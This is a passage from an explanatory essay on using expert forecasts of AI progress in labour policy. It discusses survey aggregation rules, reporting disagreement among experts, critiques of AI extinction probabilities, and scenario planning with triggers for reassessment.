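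The ministry should choose its rule for combining the answers before they arrive, and then publish what the other common rules would have given. If a probability is 31% under one rule and 19% under another, the experts disagree a lot, and readers should see their individual answers.

### From three answers to a curve

The AI Impacts surveys collect only three points from each person, each a year and a probability. To turn these into a headline like "50% by 2047", the organisers first fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's points by minimising the squared error in the probabilities. Then they take the mean of all the curves' probabilities for each year. The headline year is the one in which this mean reaches 50%.

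In his reanalysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski changed these steps one at a time. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points, and some of the fits were very poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve's value was 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used a better measure of error, or more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones had little effect on the average.

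The rule for combining the curves mattered much more. Replacing the mean with the median gave a steeper curve for every milestone he examined, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. For the automation of all occupations, the mean reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. A minority of very low answers can produce such a late date. If a quarter of respondents give a probability near zero for the next few centuries, the mean can't rise much above 75% in that time, even if everyone else is certain.

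Adamczewski prefers the median but says he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. For a ministry that worries about early automation, the mean has the advantage of reflecting the minority of respondents who gave the automation of all occupations by 2040 a high probability. Most respondents gave it a very low probability, so the median is very low however high the minority's estimates are.

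Other ways of combining the answers failed. When respondents were asked when there would be a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people typed enormous numbers. The geometric mean of odds didn't work either, since many curves reach 0% or 100%. If the analyst first raises every probability below 10% to 10% and lowers every one above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean of odds gives about the same result as the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean therefore treats "one in a thousand" almost the same as "one in ten".

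### What to put in the report

Of his proposed changes, Adamczewski was most confident about showing how far the experts disagree, which would leave the headline figure unchanged. His merged forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 60%. A minister who reads only "20% by 2048" would not know that a quarter of the experts think full automation by that date is almost impossible and another quarter think it is more likely than not.

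Earlier charts from the same surveys showed a narrow band around the average curve, which is easy to misread as the range of individual answers. The band is a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average. A large survey can measure the average very precisely even when the profession is deeply divided. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

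Readers will also simplify the results. Adamczewski found seven articles that quoted a date from the 2023 survey, and six of them gave only the date for tasks. He recommends a short summary with two points on the curve instead of a single year, such as "unlikely (20%) by 2048, but probably (80%) by 2103". An organiser who writes this summary has some influence over what others quote.

With invented results, the ministry's own summary could read like this:

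> We asked what share of people aged 25 to 54 will do at least one hour of paid work a week in 2045. The median answer from the 24 economists was 77%, and half answered between 72% and 82%. The median answer from the 16 builders was 58%, and half answered between 45% and 68%. The builders expect AI to do most office tasks by 2035. Most of the economists accept this but expect new jobs to replace many of those lost.

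The last two sentences are the most useful because the minister can see from them what the dispute is about. The ministry should also publish the anonymous reasons, the answers from both rounds and the code that combined them. If employment falls quickly in 2031, someone can check which arguments implied it would and which have failed.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused human extinction, and nothing similar enough has happened to use instead. The second is to calculate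 the risk from a well-tested theory, as scientists can for some other rare events, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is to rely on the forecasters' own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

They also argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help, because ordinary scoring can't show whether someone judges tiny probabilities well. They are right about the scoring. If an event has a 0.01% chance and a forecaster says 1%, she is wrong by a factor of 100, but her expected Brier score is worse by only about 0.0001. She could make this error on every rare event and still look like an excellent forecaster. Finally, they think a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

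Numbers state opinions more clearly than words do, but that doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that governments may treat the opinions as measurements. Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events earlier in 2024, roughly on the grounds that they are clearer. People who call a disaster "unlikely" may mean 20% or one in a million, and a number shows which they mean.

A stronger reply is that a government can't avoid judging how likely a disaster is. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the disaster were otherwise going to happen. The precaution is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 1%, so a government that does nothing is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it refuses to estimate it.

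But the same calculation shows when the objection is right. AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave human extinction from AI a 3% chance, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. On either estimate, the government should take a precaution that is worthwhile at a risk of 0.1% and reject one that is worthwhile only at 10% or more. The decision depends on whom the government believes only when the threshold lies between 0.38% and 3%, and it has no good evidence for choosing between the two groups. In that case, it should look for a cheaper precaution, or one with other benefits, before relying on either number.

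The objection is also weaker for other questions in AI forecasting. Economists who forecast employment can compare their forecasts with decades of data on past changes. People can check forecasts about next year's AI systems within a year. The date of AGI is an intermediate case, because AGI has no precedent but some of what it depends on, such as computing power and investment, follows measurable trends.

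### Scenarios and triggers for reassessment

Sarma and colleagues propose a way to use forecasts without trusting the exact numbers. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would have serious consequences and needs preparation. Governments could treat early AGI the same way. They would then use forecasts to help decide which futures to plan for, and an error of a few percentage points would matter much less.

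The two medians in the invented summary already suggest two scenarios for the labour ministry, one with 77% of people in paid work and one with 58%. The ministry can test each policy against both. Better employment statistics and faster benefit payments would help in either case, so it can start on them now. A large cut in university places for accountants makes sense only in the second scenario, so the ministry should wait for more evidence before making it. It shouldn't plan for the average of the two, about 68%, because few people in either group expect that outcome.

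How long to wait depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest that security measures should start as soon as a dangerous capability exists, even if nobody has deployed it. Help for workers can wait until people lose jobs, but only if the system for delivering it is ready. New unemployment insurance or retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, so a ministry that starts when jobs disappear will be too late.

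Sarma and colleagues want agreed triggers for a new assessment, but they warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy much. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people will dispute what it means when AI reaches it.

A trigger that only calls for reassessment avoids this problem but is easy to ignore. The ministry could reduce that risk by specifying who must act and how soon. For example, if employment among people aged 25 to 54 falls by two percentage points in a year without a recession, the chief statistician calls the panel together within a month, and the minister must publish a reply to its new forecast. A second trigger could be AI reaching by 2028 the level on office tasks that the builders estimated for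 2030. That would give the ministry some warning before the effects appear in employment.

This approach works only if change is slow enough to watch. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before they have the evidence. The ministry should therefore start now, without waiting for any trigger, on the measures that are cheapest and take longest to prepare, such as the law that would let it extend unemployment benefits quickly.
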